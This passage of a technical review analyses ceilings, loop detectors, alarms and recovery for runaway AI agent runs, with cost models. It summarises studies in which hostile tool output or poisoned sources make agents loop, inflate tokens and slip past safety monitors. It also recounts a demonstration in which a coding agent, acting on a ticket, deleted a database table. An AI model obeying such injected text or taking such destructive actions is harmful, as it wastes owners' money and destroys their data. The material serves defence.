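The study tested only two models, both from one open-weight family, on tasks that each used tools from a single server. The context held only 16,000 tokens. A context that small can't grow much, so these runs can't show how much a fault would cost for an agent with a context of several hundred thousand tokens. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, assigned the scores.

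### Runs that an attacker prolongs

An agent normally stops when its model judges the task complete, but text the model reads during the task can distort that judgement. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight agents that used the same program with different models. The agents attempted 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and the output from their tools contained hostile text.

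Ten fixed types of text lengthened the runs to an average of 2.33 times their normal number of steps. An automated method that adapted the text to each model raised the average to 3.57 times, with a maximum of 25 times. The effect of the fixed texts varied by model, from an average of 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini.

In the worked example for ceilings, a typical successful run takes 12 steps. An average attack would lengthen it to 43 steps and waste about $15. That is far below the ceiling of 145 steps, which is set high enough to spare long healthy runs. The extreme attack, which lengthens a run 25-fold, would need 300 steps, so the ceiling would stop it. If an attacker can reach 1,000 runs, the average attack costs the owner about $15,000 without reaching any per-run limit, though a shared daily budget could still stop it.

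Runs lengthened less on tasks with checkable answers. One type of text lengthened runs by a factor of 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent can more easily verify that a mathematics task is finished. This supports using a progress check that measures something outside the model, such as passing tests, though the team didn't evaluate one.

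The study used simulated tools and generated their results to fit each task. This removed accidents such as unreachable web pages, but it also means the study measured changes in run length, not success at real work.

A hostile tool can also prolong a run while still letting the agent reach the right answer. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tool servers so that agents made long chains of unnecessary calls and wrote far more text than the task needed. They tested six models on simple tasks that normally need one tool. The largest increase was 658-fold, with Mistral Large writing an average of 57,255 tokens per question instead of 87. The smallest was about 66-fold.

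The attack got past the limit on each reply without breaking it. A single reply could contain at most 16,384 tokens, but six replies could contain 98,304. A limit per reply is therefore no limit on a run. (The figure of 658 counts the tokens that the model wrote. At an assumed price of $10 per million, they would cost 57 cents instead of less than a tenth of a cent, so even this attack could fit within a budget of a dollar.)

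Zhou and colleagues also tested caps on tokens and tool calls for the whole session. These limited the cost, so the table marks them as tested for varied but unproductive work. They didn't reliably stop the attack, because the chains adapted to use as much of the cap as possible. The team counted an attack as successful only if the user still got a correct answer, so the attack's continued success under tight caps also means that users often still got correct answers.

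Monitors did much worse. The team prompted the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, read the full log. Each monitor flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, though the same monitors flagged an older type of attack far more often. Safety models like these look for harmful content, and the text in the new attack was harmless apart from its length. An owner who wants a second model to detect waste has to ask it about waste, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues did when they gave their reasoning monitor a list of errors.

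The attack also slowed other users' normal work on the same machines by about half, and in one case from 4,001 tokens a second to 1,417. A money budget for the attacked run doesn't measure that slowdown.

All of these tests took place in a simulator, with one tool per task. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a related attack on a realistic installation of OpenClaw, an agent that users can extend with downloadable skills. They used three commercial models and incurred real bills. Under attack, the median number of tokens read was between 2.74 and 16.40 times as high as for normal requests.

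That range is much lower than 658, but the two results are compatible. One counts tokens read and the other tokens written, and a ratio depends heavily on its baseline. In a bare simulator where a normal answer takes 87 tokens, the same waste produces a much larger ratio than in a real agent, which sends long instructions and skill descriptions with every call. Some agents in the realistic test also wrote short scripts that did the unnecessary work with fewer tokens, while others used many tokens on trial and error. A test report should therefore give the extra cost in dollars as well as the ratio.

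Dong and colleagues kept failed and timed-out runs in their results. Leaving them out would have hidden runs in which the owner paid and got no answer. For safety, they also switched off the features that let OpenClaw start skills on a schedule, and any test with a real account should include the same precaution.

### Paying again for old tool output

The owner pays for the whole context again at every step, so one large tool result can become expensive. If a tool returns 20,000 tokens at step 5 of a 50-step run, the model reads them at each of the remaining 45 steps, for a total of 900,000 tokens. At $3 per million tokens and without caching, that result costs $2.70, even if the tool was free.

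Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured how far a hostile tool could exploit this. In 243 test runs with six families of models, the total number of tokens read was up to 14,293 times the number in the first call. This ratio overstates the attack's effect because it compares the total with one call instead of a normal run. Even without an attack, the 50-step run in the earlier token calculation reads 295 times as much as its first call, and the 200-step run reads 4,180 times as much.

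The most expensive normal session cost $0.025, and the most expensive attack cost $3.40. Of the 69 attack sessions with a known cost, 51 went over $0.10, the level the team used for an automatic cut-off. The cut-off would have missed the other 18 runaways, though each cost less than $0.10.

The same cap also interfered with legitimate work. At $0.10, it was four times the cost of the most expensive normal session in that measurement, but when Mistral Small 4 attempted the 24 longer legitimate jobs under this cap, only 13 succeeded. Under a budget that allowed more spending as long as a job was making progress, 22 succeeded, and the budget interrupted no job before it was complete.

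Most of the nine additional successes were probably false stops under the fixed cap. The experiment covers only 24 jobs and one model, but it shows why testers need long legitimate jobs as well as typical ones. A cap tested only on the short sessions would have passed with no false stops. The progress-based budget needs evidence of progress that a hostile tool can't easily fake, such as an independent check of the job's output.

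Removing old results from the context avoids paying for them again, but the agent may need them later. The team compared keeping the full results, deleting them and compressing them by fixed rules, using models from two providers. Keeping everything raised the average session cost by 21.2% to 35.9%, after caching discounts. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents succeeded on only two after deletion, with either provider. With compression, they succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

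Few tool developers appear to have added protection. The team searched 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software and found a visible safeguard of this kind in only 71. None had all four types the team looked for: limits on context size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending. But these guards belong mainly in the software that runs the agent, so the search is weaker evidence of how many agents are unprotected.

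### A simulation with three controls at once

SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports on a simulation by the security firm Forcepoint in which a research assistant reads a poisoned source. The source keeps supplying more topics to investigate, so the assistant's tasks multiply. The assistant made 500 tool calls and spent $10 without limits, compared with one call and $0.02 with them.

The unprotected run cost $10 because Forcepoint chose to end it at 500 calls and price each call at $0.02. A cap of 5,000 calls would have raised the bill to $100 and made the comparison more dramatic. The tool lookup was also simulated, and Forcepoint had not yet seen this attack in the real world.

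The protected assistant had a call budget, a limit on recursion depth and a circuit breaker, which stops the run when it detects excessive fan-out. All three were on together, so we can't tell from the simulation which one worked. Finding out would take at least three more runs, each with only one control on. A depth limit alone might have done little, since a single level can contain hundreds of topics.

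Stopping after one call may also leave work unfinished, which the $0.02 figure doesn't measure. If the user asked for a survey of many sources, reading only one is close to a false stop. A fair test would include a legitimate source with a long list of related topics and check whether the assistant still finished its work.

Forcepoint based the scenario on the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list of security risks from OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. Unbounded consumption, its term for uncontrolled resource use, ranks sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It ranked tenth in the 2025 edition.

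In its announcement, OWASP describes the new list as expert judgement tested against thousands of real incidents. The category's rise in rank suggests that specialists take the risk more seriously, but it doesn't measure how often agents run away. The category also covers attacks that copy a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, and its rank depends on how the other nine risks have changed.

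SC Media also quotes an example from the OWASP document in which the cost of a turn grows from about $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost grows steadily, the first 50 turns cost about $6 and the whole run about $25. A spending-rate alarm set at $0.25 a turn would trip roughly halfway through, so the coverage table marks it as late for context growth, although it would still save three-quarters of the money.

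### Harm that is cheap and happens once

Neither hard bounds nor soft signals can detect a harmful action that costs little and happens only once. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm Eve Security. A developer asked the coding agent Cursor to carry out a fix described in Linear, a task-tracking program. A few tool calls later, the agent had deleted a database table of insurance claims.

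An agent can delete a database table while staying far below any sensible limit. It doesn't have to repeat a call or spend an unusual amount, and a progress check that counts changes to the database would count the deletion as progress. Lowering the limit to ten steps would prevent much of the agent's useful work and still leave enough steps to delete the table.

In its 2026 list, OWASP ranks this kind of risk third, above runaway spending. OWASP calls the category *excessive agency*, meaning that a system has more power to act than it should. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident records agree most clearly on this risk.

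A test plan should therefore include an attempt at one forbidden action, such as deleting a table, on a copy of the data, to check that something other than the runaway defences blocks it. For the insurance claims, a database account without permission to delete tables would have been enough.

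## Combining high ceilings with early alarms

A high ceiling and an early alarm can each make up for the other's weakness. If the alarm catches most runaways, few of them reach the ceiling, so the owner can set it higher and stop fewer healthy runs. The ceiling still stops any runaway the alarm misses, so the alarm doesn't have to be perfect.

Whether this saves money depends mostly on what a false alarm costs, and therefore on what the system does when the alarm trips.

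### Adding an alarm to the cost example

In the earlier worked example, with invented figures, a ceiling of about 145 steps gave the lowest cost, $0.98 per run. Suppose the owner adds a detector that catches 90% of runaways at step 15 and misfires on 5% of normal runs. Each misfire costs $2, roughly the price of having somebody glance at a paused run and let it continue. The avoidable cost per run becomes

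cost(*c*) = *p* · *k* · (*d* · *s* + (1 − *d*) · *c*) + (1 − *p*) · (*f* · *A* + *V* · (1 − *F*(*c*))),

where

- *d* is the share of runaways that the detector catches, here 90%;
- *s* is the step at which it catches them, here 15;
- *f* is the share of normal runs on which it misfires, here 5%;
- *A* is the cost of one false alarm, here $2.

The other symbols keep their meanings and values: 1% of runs are runaways, a step costs $0.50 and a false stop costs $40.

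| Set-up | Runaways | False alarms | False stops | Total per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 145, no alarm | $0.73 | None | $0.25 | $0.98 |
| Ceiling of 145, with the alarm | $0.14 | $0.10 | $0.25 | $0.49 |
| Ceiling of 265, with the alarm | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.34 |
| Ceiling of 265, no alarm | $1.33 | None | $0.04 | $1.36 |

With the alarm, the best ceiling is about 265 steps. Only one runaway in ten now reaches the ceiling, so raising it by one step adds a twentieth of a cent to the expected cost of runaways, rather than half a cent. The higher ceiling stops 0.1% of good runs instead of 0.64%.

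Most of the saving comes from the alarm, which halves the cost even if the owner leaves the ceiling alone. Raising the ceiling then saves another 15 cents. An owner who raises the ceiling first, without a working alarm, pays $1.36 per run, which is more than before. The same happens if a change of model disables the alarm without the owner noticing.

A weaker detector justifies a smaller increase. If it catches only half the runaways, the best ceiling is about 175 steps and the cost is $0.72.

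The 90% is also an average over all runaways, and misses may come in groups. A repetition detector, for instance, misses nearly every runaway in which the calls vary. If the detector missed all 100 runs in the earlier case of runs that loop on the same night, they would cost $13,250 with a ceiling of 265 steps, instead of $7,250. This makes the shared daily budget even more important.

### What a false alarm may cost

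If the alarm kills the run, each misfire is a false stop and costs $40 instead of $2. Although the detector is as accurate as before, the total rises to about $2.22 per run, more than twice the cost of having no alarm.

The break-even point is about $15 per false alarm. The totals below use the 265-step ceiling and assume that every response ends a real runaway at step 15.

| Response to the alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Total per run |
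|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | $0.50, for one extra step | $0.26 |
| A pause and a quick look | $2 | $0.34 |
| A handover that takes a person 20 minutes | $15 | $0.98 |
| Termination | $40 | $2.22 |

Throttling isn't in the table because slowing a runaway doesn't end it.

Automatic termination can still make sense with a more precise detector. In the example, it works better than the ceiling alone if the detector wrongly flags fewer than about 1.9% of normal runs and catches 90% of runaways. Under the calibration rule of Sadhuka and colleagues, an owner would need about 160 successful runs to certify that rate, compared with 59 to certify a rate of 5%.

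### From a message to termination

Agents often correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browsed the web, edited documents and worked across several applications. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. In 172 of those recoveries, nothing in the record showed that the agent had noticed the error beforehand. This is a good reason to start with a response that does little harm to an agent that was about to recover anyway, although an error isn't a runaway and a recovery can still waste many steps.

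The least disruptive response to an early alarm is a message to the agent. The tianpan.co blog post *Agent Circuit Breakers* recommends telling the agent that it has repeated a call with the same result and should try another approach or report failure. If the loop continues after one more step, the software ends the run. The post claims that this greatly reduces false positives but gives no data.

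*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses an open model with 30 billion parameters to analyse DNA samples in 16 stages, each with a cap of 200 tool calls. When the model keeps making the same call, the software sends it a message to stop using tools and write its closing summary. This happened 14 times in six sessions. The message stopped 12 of the loops, and the other two ran until they reached the cap.

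Stopping the loop didn't always save the work. Of the 12 stages in which the message stopped the loop, 8 succeeded and 4 failed, with three of the failures in the same stage of the analysis. All 12 still count as successes in preventing waste, because even the failed stages stopped consuming resources. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate at which the message stops loops could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 98%.

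Guo and colleagues also tested the message on two simulated models, one programmed to stop looping when told to and the other never to stop. Both behaved as programmed, which confirms that the software delivers the message but doesn't show how real models respond.

The DeLoop experiments were less encouraging. Returning an old result with a warning hardly changed how often agents proposed repeat calls. This may be because RADAgent's message is an order to finish, whereas DeLoop's warning left the agent free to carry on. An order to finish does little harm if the work is already done, but it effectively terminates a healthy run that is only halfway through. The gentler "try something else" is therefore a better first message when the detector often flags healthy runs by mistake.

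If a message is the only response and one runaway in seven ignores it, as in RADAgent, the total in the worked example rises from $0.26 to $0.42, because those runaways continue to the ceiling. A stronger response a few steps later would remove most of that increase.

Throttling makes an agent wait between calls or reduces the number of agents working at once. It protects the services that the agents use and gives people more time to react. AWS recommends throttling for sustained heavy use and stopping individual runaways. *Orchestrator hardening primitives*, the documentation for Bernstein, describes how this program for coordinating coding agents throttles them automatically. If more than 20% of recent tasks end in errors, Bernstein lowers the limit on simultaneous agents by one, to a minimum of one. It raises the limit again after errors have stayed below 5% for about two minutes. The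 error rate is a soft signal that directly lowers a ceiling, and a false alarm only slows the work.

A pause with a checkpoint stops the agent's spending at once and preserves its work. It should take effect between steps, after any grace period that a half-finished write needs. The $2 in the worked example assumes that someone checks the run soon. An overnight pause may cost much more, because charges for rented servers continue and the agent's working files may change in the meantime. Before continuing, the agent should reread anything that could have changed.

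In a handover, a person takes over the partial work or decides how it should continue. A post on tianpan.co recommends this over termination because the customer gets something better than an error message and the team gets a labelled example for later tests. The post also argues that the team that set the threshold will notice false alarms because its own members have to deal with them. That is sensible, but if their time costs $45 an hour, a handover reaches the $15 break-even point after 20 minutes, so a company that hands over every flagged run may do better without the detector.

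Stopping a run saves the most when it was going to fail and loses the most when it would have succeeded. *Learn then Bet* tested a learned monitor on a coding agent that used the small model Ministral 3 8B. The monitor saved 34% of all tokens, with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. The agent solved only 18% of its tasks without the monitor, and 22% of the runs the monitor let finish were correct. These percentages would fit 120 runs, of which the monitor stopped 32, including 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. An owner might accept that trade for an agent that fails four times out of five, but probably not for one that usually succeeds.

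Before the software reports a terminated run as a failure, it should check whether the work is already done. In six cases, RADAgent's model had used all 200 tool calls in a stage although valid output files were already on the disk. The software found the files and counted the stages as successes. However, its check was shallow and could miss errors in files that existed. In a test with 87 deliberately introduced faults, it caught only 39.

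When responses run in sequence, each needs its own limit. Guo and colleagues removed a file that a stage needed and left no backup. The software was supposed to try simple repairs and then call a separate repair agent. Instead it repeated the stage five times, never called the repair agent, and ran until the test timed out. The recovery procedure itself caused the waste, so the calls a response makes should also count toward the task's budget.

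### Warnings at 80% of the budget

Some systems set their alarms at percentages of the ceiling. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026), a method for running many coding agents at once, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, throttling at 90% and a halt at 100%. The paper lists this scheme among its safeguards against runaway costs but doesn't measure its effect. Bernstein warns at 80%, prepares to shut down non-essential work at 95%, and stops at 100%.

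Suppose an agent has a budget of $100 and spends $5 a minute. The warning comes after 16 minutes, and without throttling the agent halts 4 minutes later. If the software cuts the spending rate to a tenth at 90% of the budget, the last $10 lasts 20 minutes instead of 2, so a person has 22 minutes to react after the warning. With a $1,000 budget and no throttling, the accounting agent that spent more than $800 a minute would have halted about 15 seconds after the warning, too soon for anyone to react.

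These warnings make a halt less abrupt, but they come too late to serve as early alarms. With a ceiling of 265 steps, a warning at 80% comes at step 212 and can save at most 53 steps, or $26.50, while the detector that trips at step 15 saves 250 steps, or $125. Raising the ceiling delays the warning by the same proportion. An alarm meant to justify a high ceiling therefore has to measure something other than the share of the budget used, such as repetition, progress or the rate of spending.

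Carbowitz and Kumar have a separate detector for repeated commands. One of their agents ran the same installation command more than 100 times and used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. The software now halts an agent after five or more identical commands and asks a person what to do.

### An experiment that combines budgets, detection and recovery

Chen and colleagues, who built the token gateway, have come closest to testing the combination. Their system combines the subtask budgets and token reservations described earlier with a detector that runs while the agent works. The detector compares calls, results and verified changes in the outside state over recent steps. It triggers on identical calls, repeated errors and stretches without progress, and it makes no model calls of its own.

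If a budget runs out or the detector trips, the software freezes the subtask and starts a recovery procedure.

1. It settles the token charges still outstanding and checks which actions actually took effect. It never repeats an action whose outcome it can't establish.
2. It builds a fresh context from verified facts and leaves out any material it has isolated as suspect.
3. The agent tries the subtask again with the same permissions, paying from a recovery pool that holds 10% of the run's total tokens.
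4. The software checks the result independently before the next subtask can start.

Because nothing refills the pool and a run gets at most three attempts, a failure that keeps recurring can't keep producing new money.

The team compared the full system with an agent that split tasks into subtasks the same way but had no token budgets, gateway, detector or recovery. Both had a limit of 100 steps and a deadline of 35 minutes. The full system also capped each run at 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, and each tool call at two minutes. The test used 127 customer-service tasks and two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

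On normal work, agents succeeded about as often with the defence as without it. Token use hardly changed, rising by 0.2% with Qwen and falling by 1.4% with DeepSeek.

The attacks put hostile material into what the agent read. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each.

| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Saving | Success, undefended and defended |
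|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

With DeepSeek, the savings were about 74%, 14% and 8%. The defended agent also solved fewer tasks than the undefended one at the highest intensity of the second and third attacks.

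The defence in the second row cut total token use by 22.5%, but it did not reduce the tokens used per solved task. Success fell from 57% to 43%, so the undefended agent used about 482,000 tokens for each task it solved and the defended agent about 495,000.

The false timeouts come closest to an ordinary runaway loop, but they are the weakest test of the three. The attack raised the undefended agent's use by only 22% above the normal level of about 179,400 tokens, so even a defence that restored normal use would have saved only about 18%. Four errors don't amount to a runaway loop, and the experiment doesn't show what the defence would save in one lasting hundreds of steps.

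Chen and colleagues then switched off recovery and kept everything else. The success rates below are for Qwen and cover all intensities of each attack.

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Added messages | 58% | 21% |
| Padded tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False timeouts | 55% | 31% |

Without recovery, the defended agent in the study solved 21% of tasks under the added messages, while the undefended agent solved 57% even at the attack's highest intensity. Budgets and alarms that only end the work can therefore lower the success rate more than the attack does. Runs with recovery used only 19% to 39% of the tokens in the pool.

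Chen and colleagues conclude that recovery does more than give the agent another attempt, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they didn't compare recovery with a plain retry that had the same number of tokens. The fresh context probably helps because it leaves out the hostile text, but some of the gain may come from trying again.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of budgets from the effect of anomaly detection. Both were always on or off together, along with the gateway's limits on the size of tool results and a rule that discards most of a subtask's history once the subtask is complete. The defended agent used between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens whether the padded result was 64 KiB or 512 KiB. One of the defenses evidently acted on the oversized result before the agent could read it many times, but a size limit or a refused reservation could have done that without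 a detector. To separate the effects, the team would need to run the same attacks with budgets alone and with the detector alone.

The budgets weren't especially high either. The team calibrated them so that about 5% of normal tasks would need more, then added a margin of 2%. The study is therefore better evidence for tight budgets with an easy way to continue than for high ceilings with early alarms. That fits the cost formula, which gives a lower ceiling when a false stop does little harm.

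### What deployed systems do

No one seems to have measured how many deployed agents combine high ceilings with early alarms, or how much they save by doing so. Plenty of guidance recommends combining limits with alarms, and people who recommend this particular pairing sometimes describe it as how production systems work.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives the most detailed advice. Besides the layered budgets described earlier, *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends cutoffs that act before costs become serious. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* adds alarms based on an agent's normal behaviour, a written procedure for investigating each kind of anomaly, and alerts to the team that owns the agent. The design is coherent, and much of it would apply on any cloud. But AWS's advice on cutoffs doesn't include how far above normal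 use to set a ceiling, so it supports using both defences but not high ceilings in particular.

AWS also lists problems to watch for, including teams that detect anomalies but don't route the alerts, and teams that respond to every alert the same way. Presumably it has seen these problems among its customers, though it gives no numbers.

A framework's documentation is better evidence of what the software can do than of which features its users have turned on. Bernstein builds a budget guard into every run, but the default budget is unlimited, so the warnings at 80% and 95% can't trigger until someone sets a budget. Counting Bernstein installations would therefore overstate the number of protected agents.

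The closest thing to a measurement of deployed agents is the survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which suggests that their runs are short. It found that 68% take fewer than 10 steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% take fewer than 5. In 16 of the study's 20 detailed cases, the agent followed a workflow people had set in advance. Developers said in interviews that they deliberately limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and each step took time.

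A planned hand-back after eight steps isn't the same as a hard bound at eight steps, and neither figure covers alarms. The survey is also from 2025, and people have since given agents much longer jobs. Still, it found that many teams kept runs short and had a person do the checking, which makes it hard to claim that high ceilings were the usual practice at the time.

Carbowitz and Kumar, who describe how their method was used in 17 repositories, also recommend fairly tight budgets. They suggest 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens for a standard task, twice what they say a typical task uses. They can set budgets this tight because they first divide the work into small tasks. In the worked example, where run lengths vary much more, a ceiling at twice the median would stop nearly a quarter of the good runs.

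### When a low ceiling is better

An alarm saves little on short, repeatable tasks. If the successful runs in the worked example still had a median of 12 steps but a spread of only 0.25, about two-thirds would take between 9 and 15 steps. A ceiling of 29 steps without an alarm would cost $0.15 per run. Adding the detector would raise the lowest possible cost to $0.18, because its false alarms would cost more than the few steps it saved. For an agent that files one kind of invoice all day, a low ceiling alone is simpler and cheaper.

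Untrusted input also weakens the pairing because an attacker can adapt to the alarm. The earlier tests included attacks that monitors flagged less than 3% of the time. Suppose 10% of runs are runaways that an attacker has designed to avoid the detector. A ceiling of 265 steps then costs about $13.29 per run, even without counting false alarms, while a ceiling of 66 costs $4.89. But the lower ceiling stops 4.4% of good runs and makes it easier for an attacker to stop an agent by giving it too much work. An owner can limit this harm by using the lower ceiling only for runs that read untrusted input and the higher one for internal work.

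An alarm that only notifies someone is worthless if nobody responds. Suppose an unattended agent takes one step a minute and the alarm sends an email at one in the morning. The run reaches a ceiling of 265 steps soon after five, having spent $132.50, and the email is still unread at eight. The alarm saved nothing, and the higher ceiling it was supposed to justify increased the loss. If this is the usual outcome, the owner pays $1.36 per run and would do better to return to a ceiling of 145 steps.

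The first response on an unattended run therefore has to be automatic. In its security guidance, AWS recommends rules that start containment automatically once an anomaly passes a set severity. A pause at step 15 would have limited the overnight loss to $7.50, but it would also delay the 5% of healthy runs that the detector flags. If the work has to be ready by morning, each of those pauses is a false stop, and the total is back at about $2.22. Sending the agent an automatic message first, and pausing it only if the same signal persists, would pause fewer healthy runs.

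Carbowitz and Kumar note that an agent waiting for a person's answer can also hold up every task that depends on it. They suggest a time limit on the wait, after which the software skips the task, abandons it or lets the agent proceed as best it can. Letting the agent proceed is a bad default for a suspected runaway, because the runaway can resume as soon as the limit expires.

One argument against raising ceilings in response to complaints, made by tianpan.co, is that doubling the cap after one failed task doubles the damage the next runaway can do. In the worked example without an alarm, doubling the ceiling from 145 to 290 steps raises the loss per runaway from $72.50 to $145 and the average cost per run from $0.98 to $1.48.

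However, the argument leaves out the false stops that a higher ceiling prevents. Doubling a ceiling of 25 steps also doubles the loss from each runaway, yet the average cost falls from $9.29 to $3.29. With the working alarm, raising the ceiling from 145 to 290 steps lowers the average cost from $0.49 to $0.34. The owner can't tell from one failed task which of these situations applies, but can let that task continue under a one-time exception and leave the general ceiling alone until there are enough recorded runs to recalculate it.
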